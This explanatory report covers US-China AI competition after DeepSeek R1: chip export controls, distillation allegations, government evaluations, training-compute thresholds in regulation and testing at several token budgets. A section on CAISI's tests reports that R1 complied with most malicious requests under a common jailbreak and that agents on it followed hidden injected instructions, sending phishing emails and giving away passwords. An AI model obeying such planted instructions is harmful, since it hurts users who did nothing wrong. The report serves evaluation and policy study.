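The United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China in 2025 and then loosened them. In April the Trump administration began to require a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, which halted sales. It promised in July to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review such sales case by case. Nvidia still could not sell its best chips in China. In September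 2026 Osmonbekov wrote that the restrictions were still pushing China towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei, and cited a White House report that puts 74% of the world's computing power for AI in the United States.

### Training on American models' outputs

Some American officials and companies instead attributed R1 to copying. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation. DeepSeek told the Nature paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though the base model had read web pages that contained some OpenAI output.

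The accusations became much more detailed in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, and Google reported similar attempts against Gemini, according to Just Security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic alleged that the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate and common way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models, but objected to the use of fake accounts, the violation of its terms of use and the copying of a competitor's models.

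In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, 2026). In a joint advisory that September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six companies, including Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies described buyers sharing premium subscriptions and a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from. They consider distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, and call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained this way. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", according to Osmonbekov.

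The 16 million alleged exchanges are enough to matter for training a model. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train several small models to reason well. The alleged total is 20 times that number, though it covers three companies and not every exchange would make a good training example.

The case that R1 itself was distilled from American models is weaker. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of them came out after R1, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which could explain some of these entries. But the list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, all after the stated period ended. It omits o1, the model R1 most resembled, whose raw reasoning OpenAI had hidden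 from users.

Copying also could not explain R1-Zero's improvement during training, because reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts and an automatic check. Distilled data might still have improved the base model or the examples that DeepSeek used later. The allegations about the Chinese models of 2026 are more specific and more plausible. For instance, the agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. It is harder to establish how much this data improved Kimi K3.

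### Government tests and bans on the app

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models, including R1 and its May update, with four American models on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Although DeepSeek was famous for its low cost, one American model matched its performance for 35% less on average.

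In CAISI's security tests, the updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads divert it from the user's task. Agents running on the updated R1 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American models, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

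An open-weight model's refusals are easy to remove, so the jailbreak figure matters less than it seems to for deliberate misuse. Hijacking is a more serious problem for ordinary businesses because it harms users who did nothing wrong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American AI "dominates" and that DeepSeek is "trailing far behind", a description that fit the security results better than the capability results.

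Governments had begun restricting the app long before these tests, mainly because DeepSeek stored users' data in China. Italy's data protection authority blocked it on 30 January 2025. Within days, Taiwan, Australia and Texas barred it from government devices, and several other American states later did the same. South Korea suspended new downloads in February and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

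These measures did little to stop the spread of the models. People who run R1 on their own computers send no data to DeepSeek, but the model is still easy to hijack. According to CAISI, downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms rose nearly 1,000% after January 2025.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In spring 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it found to be the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. It used a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. With both on CAISI's scale, where 200 points multiply the odds of success by three, the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta$ is

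$$P=\frac{1}{1+3^{-(\theta-\delta)/200}}$$

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Under the formula, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 performed much like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models only two months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference:

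| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public set (grid puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

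DeepSeek V4 was close to the American models on the first three, which are public and well known. It was far behind on PortBench and the grid puzzles, whose tasks are not public, and on the hacking challenges, where CAISI estimated the score from a subset of the tasks. DeepSeek may have prepared its model for the well-known tests, or the model may be worse at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. CAISI is hardly a neutral party, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

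Assessments of Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed a similar contrast in July. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap to "weeks". Four days later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the model scored 32.2% in a UK–US test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

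The gap between US and Chinese AI looks small when expressed as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), published by a state newspaper, gave about 3% in October. These figures depend heavily on which tests are included. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 3 points in mathematics, where GPT-5.5 had a perfect score and could not have led by more, and by 34 points on PortBench.

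A lag in months is easier to interpret, but it depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If American progress speeds up, the same difference in ability equals fewer months. Recent estimates range from four months, in a Mozilla report covered by Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, to as many as nine, in Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The tests with non-public tasks, which are the hardest to prepare for, support estimates in the upper half of that range.

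For many buyers the difference hardly matters. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, a company that measures businesses' use of AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones. More Chinese companies also build strong models than in January 2025, when the alarm was about DeepSeek alone. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Amodei had expected the period when many companies could build good reasoning models to end quickly. It hasn't, although the best models still come from a few American companies.

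On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. R1 would therefore stay freely available, but a future model like it might need a licence before release. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

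### Whether the race changed decisions

In his essay, Amodei clearly sets out the argument that the two countries are in a race. If only the United States and its allies have the chips for the most powerful AI, their lead might become permanent, because AI systems can help build better ones. If China also has these chips, it could put more of its talent and industry into military uses and pull ahead. On this view, even a lead of a few months, or anything that delays a rival, could be very valuable.

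There is some direct evidence that competition from DeepSeek affected companies' decisions. On the day of the sell-off, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini that Friday, though it had already planned to do so around then. In February it began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, and in August it released open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That clause is the clearest sign of competition affecting safety policy, but it doesn't mention China, and an American competitor could also trigger it.

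Anthropic and OpenAI also added their precautionary safeguards against biological misuse in the months after R1's release, so if R1 set off a general rush to abandon caution, it did not prevent these safeguards.

R1's influence on policy in Washington is easy to overstate. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on the day R1 came out, a week before the sell-off. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", did make a concrete change by directing CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Chip policy fits the idea of a race less well. The administration allowed sales of the H20 and H200 to China in return for a share of the revenue, although a government intent on keeping its lead would presumably have blocked them. Supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Blocking sales and allowing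 them can both be defended as ways to win the race, so the goal of winning gives little reason to choose one over the other.

Some writers think the United States and China are pursuing different goals. Wu (2026) argues in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?* that China is aiming for mass adoption with cheap, good-enough models, which would reduce the profits from the best American ones. If so, China's eight-month lag matters less than American officials suppose, and the growth in downloads matters at least as much as the benchmark scores.

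In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) accept that the gap between American and Chinese models matters, but ask how it would change if American companies slowed down to work on safety. They divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. The second part would grow more slowly if American models improved more slowly. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to reduce.

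In the American case against China, the claim that Chinese companies depend on distillation is in tension with the claim that they could overtake an American industry that slowed down. If distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development, as the security agencies maintain, Chinese companies would have less to copy after a slowdown and would have trouble overtaking the American industry. The risk of a slowdown depends on how much of Chinese development is homegrown, which nobody has measured well.

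## Why rules based on training compute fit reasoning models poorly

R1 also exposed a weakness in how lawmakers had chosen which AI models to scrutinize. In *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Caparelli Piochi estimates that R1's training used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and applies stricter rules to it. R1 used about a third of that amount and still matched o1 in mathematics.

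### Why lawmakers counted FLOP

Regulators who want to examine the most capable models need a way to identify them. Training compute worked well for this because, for years, models trained with more of it were predictably more capable. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists practical advantages too. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and companies that rent out the chips can verify it without learning the developers' secrets. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small companies. Developers couldn't easily evade a threshold either, because training with less compute generally produced a weaker model.

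One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed.

| Rule | Threshold | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
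| US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded in January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Notify the government, report on security, share the results of adversarial tests |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, along with a revenue threshold | Publish safety information |

### Inference for users and inference for training

In October 2025, Ord argued in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that these rules were based on a period of AI development that might be ending. Reports suggested that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, and developers were turning to inference compute instead. The effect on regulation depends on whether they use it in deployment, to give each user a better answer, or inside training, to produce material that the next model learns from.

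If most computation goes to answering users, fewer copies of a new model can run at once. Amodei has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model can later run millions of copies of it. If each answer takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. The first AI systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do. Ord sees a benefit in this, because policymakers and safety researchers could study such systems before the systems changed the economy.

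A model's weights (its trained parameters) would also be worth somewhat less to a thief, who avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for every answer. An open-weight model that needs huge amounts of computation to perform well is less useful to most people and spreads dangerous abilities less widely. But someone who needs only a few answers, such as a person seeking help with a biological weapon, could spend a large budget on them, and more of the available models would then be good enough.

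Governments would find it harder to track what developers were doing. A big pre-training run works best in one very large data center, while inference can run in many smaller ones. Monitoring the largest sites would therefore reveal less, and chip export controls and checks on cloud customers would be less effective.

Using inference compute inside training has nearly the opposite effects. A developer can let a model reason at great length, train a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and then repeat the process. Ord cites AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a precedent. It played 25,000 games against itself using a search through possible moves, trained its network to predict the search's choices, and started again with the improved network. After 40 days it was rated 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Even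 without the search it was rated 3,055, about professional level.

If this worked for language models, the finished model would have the gains in its weights and need no extra computation per answer. A developer could run just as many copies, and stealing or publishing the weights would matter as much as before. Ord knew of no developer that had succeeded at this with language models. The third stage of R1's training was partly similar, but it taught the model to reproduce an earlier model's long reasoning rather than to answer without it.

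The main problem for regulators would be secrecy. The EU's count includes inference used in training, so such a model would cross the threshold. By Ord's reading, though, the Act requires oversight only once a company puts the model on the EU market. Until then, the company could use a much better model internally than outsiders knew about. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's figures from November 2026 include an internal model ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The public learned this only because OpenAI chose to publish it. A study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pre-training. That would warn regulators earlier about a large model, but would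 reveal little about how much later training adds to it.

### How far inference can raise a small model

Inference compute used in deployment creates a more direct loophole, because none of the three thresholds counts it. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27. To compare the two kinds of compute, Ord cites a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI that 10 times the inference compute is worth about 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. If each tenfold increase is worth a factor of $r$, then $k$ of them bring the model to the level of one trained with

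$$10^{24}\times r^{k}\ \text{FLOP},\qquad 3\le r\le 10$$

| Increase in inference compute | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 times | 9 × 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 × 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP |
| 10,000 times | 8.1 × 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP |

Ord's figure of 10^27 is within the last range and corresponds to an r of about 5.6. Even the low end of that range is eight times the EU threshold, though just below the American ones.

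The calculation assumes the same exchange rate at every step. Ord acknowledges that performance often stops improving after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten. If improvement stopped after a hundredfold increase, the low estimate would not reach even the EU threshold. Brown and colleagues found that extra attempts help far more when a program can check the answers. Ord's example is therefore most plausible for tasks such as breaking into a computer system, where the model gets immediate feedback on whether an attempt worked.

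The exchange rate also predates o1. Reinforcement learning has since made models better at using long chains of thought, so they may gain more from extra inference than the estimate suggests. Ord points out that o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini in the ARC-AGI tests. But this compares two different models, so it doesn't show how much extra inference can improve a single model.

Cost limits how widely anyone could use this loophole. Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-level model are 10^13 tokens of pre-training and 1,000 tokens per answer. Ignoring constant factors, the model must give 10 billion answers before deployment has used as much compute as pre-training. If each answer takes 10,000 times as many tokens, only 1 million answers are needed. A company couldn't afford to give every user of a popular product answers this long, but ten such answers would take only a hundred-thousandth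 of the pre-training compute.

### What else the count misses

Epoch AI, in an essay written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, makes three objections to compute thresholds. One is that a FLOP of reasoning training can improve a model far more than a FLOP of pre-training. By Epoch AI's figures, o1 at high effort scored 95% on the hardest level of MATH and GPT-4o scored 50%, though the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. A developer that pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 10% for reasoning uses 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which is still under the EU threshold despite the large gain in ability.

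Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later training usually took about 1% as much compute and at most about 14%. But according to Ord, xAI reportedly used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on its Grok 4 model, so counting only pre-training would miss about half the total. The EU's approach suits such models better, because an explanatory recital in the Act also counts compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

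Epoch AI also objects that regulators don't count all the compute developers use. When a small model learns from a large one, the count typically covers only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. The count also leaves out the compute used to build reward models.

The remaining objection is that tools, agent software and a larger inference budget can make a model more capable after training, without any additional training compute. METR found little benefit from more elaborate agent software in its tests, but Epoch AI shows o3 doing much better with tools than without.

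Caparelli Piochi divides the problem into three gaps. "Threshold decoupling" is the loophole Ord describes, in which a model below the training-compute threshold matches leading models by using more inference. "Evaluation staleness" means the results of a safety test at one inference budget may not apply after a company deploys the model with a larger one. "Reasoning opacity" means auditors can't see hidden chains of thought and can't fully trust visible ones.

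R1 is the paper's example of threshold decoupling, but reasoning explains only part of R1's efficiency. If the training compute needed to reach a given quality falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimates, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train one year can be matched with about 2.5 × 10^24 the next. Ordinary efficiency gains would therefore have undermined a fixed threshold even without reasoning models, though more slowly.

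The paper also argues that agents widen all three gaps, because one task can involve hundreds of calls to a model and total inference can far exceed training compute. Inference can reach that level only when added up over a very large number of tasks. A task with 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each uses 50 million tokens, while Ord's typical model trains on 10 trillion.

Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget available per call, run dangerous-capability tests at that budget, and keep logs of the reasoning in high-risk uses. But a per-call budget would not count parallel attempts. The two settings in o3's ARC-AGI test differed in the number of attempts, not their length, so the declared budget could be the same for both. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that the proposals work less well for open-weight models, whose developers can state a budget but can't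 control what users do.

### Whether pre-training had slowed

Much of Ord's argument depends on pre-training having slowed. Better evidence on this appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published its record of pre-training loss. The post, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), covers models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case some of OpenAI's own code. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over $n$ tokens

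$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives 60% has a loss of 0.51.

METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

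Ord's premise therefore described OpenAI fairly well when he wrote, but within months it no longer did. Don't Worry About the Vase interprets the chart as showing that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, pre-training differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 shows that a bigger model could still achieve a lower loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues that pre-training never stopped improving and that reasoning simply drew more attention.

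The slowdown may also have been mostly limited to OpenAI. The forum post gw's Shortform (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's published loss curve offers some support for this. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies used different test data, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

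The size of OpenAI's acceleration is uncertain. Techkoll gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. OpenAI's sample of unseen code is small, and Ord suspects that the measurement partly produced the curve's shape. But such an error would have to be very large to make it reasonable again to assume that pre-training had stalled.

The reason the loss fell matters for compute thresholds. If OpenAI used much more compute, its new models are further above the legal thresholds than the old ones. If it found better methods, a model below a threshold can now be more capable than lawmakers expected. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

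### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

Heim and Koessler proposed using a FLOP count as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, not to determine which safeguards a model needs. Epoch AI and Ord both think it can still serve that purpose. The best models still tend to use a lot of training compute, and the recovery of pre-training strengthens this defense, but it doesn't justify treating every model below the threshold as safe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote at the governor's request, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that policymakers be able to replace the measure as well as change the number.

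Ord considers adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use large amounts of inference. This would have covered R1, but regulators would have to decide which models qualify, and the rule would lose some of the simplicity that made a FLOP count attractive.

Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss accounts for better methods as well as more compute, but it shares the main weakness of a pre-training threshold. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement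 learning at all. Lorica adds that a limit on pre-training would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

Another option is to regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI, rather than individual models. A company's duties would then cover its internal models and wouldn't depend on how it divided compute between training and inference. Ord thinks the risk of secret progress strengthens the case for this. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends this approach alongside rules for agents, systems built on top of models, and cloud providers, while keeping rules for models.

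Rules for large companies do little about small models that other people run. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that performed about as well as o3-mini at high effort when researchers used a new method of combining its answers. They suggest that oversight of cloud providers could help here. Ord is less hopeful about controls on computing, because inference can be spread across many more providers than a large training run can.

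Article 51 of the EU AI Act also allows the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if its training compute is below the threshold. According to Ord, California's SB 53 gives regulators no such power. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining several benchmark scores into one number and comparing it with that of a reference model. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, would set the weight of each score by finding the combination that best captures the differences between models.

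Their worked example used GPT-4o as the reference and benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond and MATH. Reasoning models soon scored far higher than GPT-4o on both, which supports their advice to update the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. Unlike a FLOP count, benchmark scores are available only after training, so regulators can't use them to anticipate a powerful model. Regulators would also have to set the amount of inference compute allowed in the tests, because the same model could exceed the threshold only when given a large token budget.

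## Testing reasoning models at several token budgets

Choosing a token budget for tests was clearly difficult even before OpenAI released o1. METR tested o1-mini and two versions of o1-preview in August and September 2024, and had access to the later o1-preview for only six days. On METR's multi-step computer tasks, the models did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. METR still reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

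OpenAI gives METR's reasons in the system card for o1-preview. The models reasoned and planned well but had trouble using tools. After METR made small changes to its agent software, such as having the agent choose among several options at each step, o1-preview's performance rose to about the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and METR believed that more inference compute or a little extra training would raise the scores further. The tests had established a lower bound on the models' abilities, but a decision about release also depends on the upper bound.

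### When a failure means the tokens ran out

A run scores zero whether the model made a mistake or hit its token limit on the way to a correct answer. If a task takes 12 million tokens, a model with a budget of 10 million will fail every time, and repeating the test will only make the zero look more reliable.

Testing at several token budgets mattered less for earlier models. METR's evaluation of GPT-4o found that agents often completed tasks at a fraction of what a person would cost, but made poor use of larger budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly added cost.

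AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI security, found that the models of November 2025 made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

Each doubling of the token budget raised AISI's success rates by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. A developer that tested only the smaller budget could wrongly conclude that the model was safely below a danger threshold.

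*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, shows that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task falls within a fairly narrow range, so success on that task rises steeply once the budget reaches the range. The overall curve looks smooth because the range differs from task to task. A larger budget therefore lets a model complete harder tasks that it may never complete in a series of short attempts.

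### An experiment on seven benchmarks

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, measured capability curves on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. Their main experiment covered three generations each of Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task in five benchmarks ten times. The researchers added earlier AISI results on two hacking tests, bringing the total to 12 models.

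A long run can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, so the researchers removed some common obstacles. When the text of a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. It could also submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the rest it received only an acknowledgement.

To draw a curve, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score. If run $i$ has a best score of $s_i$ and first reaches it after $\kappa_i$ tokens, the average score of $N$ runs at a budget of $t$ tokens is

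$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t)$$

where the last term equals 1 if $\kappa_i$ is no larger than $t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose three of five runs succeed, after 2, 6 and 9 million tokens, and the other two never do. The score is then 20% at 2 million tokens, 40% at 6 million, and 60% from 9 million upwards.

For the five main benchmarks, they compared scores at the full budget with scores at the budget that published tests usually allow, using the top of the range where published budgets differed.

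| Benchmark | What the model does | Usual budget | Full budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert questions | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Solves hard mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Completes tasks by typing commands | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes real software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
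| HealthBench (hard questions) | Replies to medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because some published tests already use large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million tokens, the bottom of the usual range, to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, a gain that testers using the lower budget would have missed.

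HealthBench is the clearest case in which longer runs didn't help, as all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and the models had no tools for HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or that the smaller model that graded their replies may have been unable to recognize further improvement.

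Some of the other curves are harder to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if, at its end, it is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten on AISI's hacking challenges. But the rule is very sensitive. Each model made 430 TerminalBench runs with feedback and 430 without, so two successes in the last doubling are enough to make either curve count as rising.

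Another rule may have made some curves look flatter than they were. To save tokens, the experiment ended a run when a separate model judged three or more answers to be equivalent. This rule ended 92% of runs without feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, 94% on FrontierMath and all of them on HealthBench. The models probably wouldn't have produced different answers, but the experiment can't show what they would have done with their remaining tokens. On TerminalBench, however, over a third of runs without feedback used the whole budget.

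### Feedback and repeated attempts

Letting models answer again improved results on all five main benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when they weren't. This feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where models gained 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without it. It made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

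Whether a test should include such feedback depends on whether a real user would have it. A hacker or a programmer often would, but someone with a hard chemistry question usually has nobody to tell them that the first five answers were wrong. The exam results with feedback therefore overstate how much the model would help that person.

Even without feedback, the curves show the score of each run's best answer, which a user might not be able to identify. Scoring the first or last answer instead lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good reply and then made it worse.

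McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run at the full budget with ten runs that each got a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks.

More compute did help on HealthBench, then, as long as a grader with the doctors' criteria picked the best of ten replies. A patient has no such grader. (For this comparison, a reply succeeded if it scored at least as well as the median across all runs, so even the 78% doesn't mean that the replies were good.)

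On long tasks, splitting a token budget across several runs helps only if each run gets enough tokens to make progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs outperformed one only when they had 23 to 30 million tokens in total. Newer models also gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Some models gain more than others from a larger token budget, so testing only at a small budget can misrank them and misstate the pace of progress. Newer models tended to score higher at the largest budget on every benchmark except HealthBench, where release date made almost no difference. Their scores also tended to rise faster with each tenfold increase in tokens on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking challenges, but this tendency was weak or absent on the other benchmarks.

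McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks to see where the improvement came from. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate runs solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks analyzed, solved them more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens per solution on four. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

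*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a separate analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds a less dramatic pattern, in which performance eventually levels off for models from every release period. The largest useful token budget has grown over time, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Newer models may mostly keep improving up to larger budgets, gaining more per token only on certain kinds of task.

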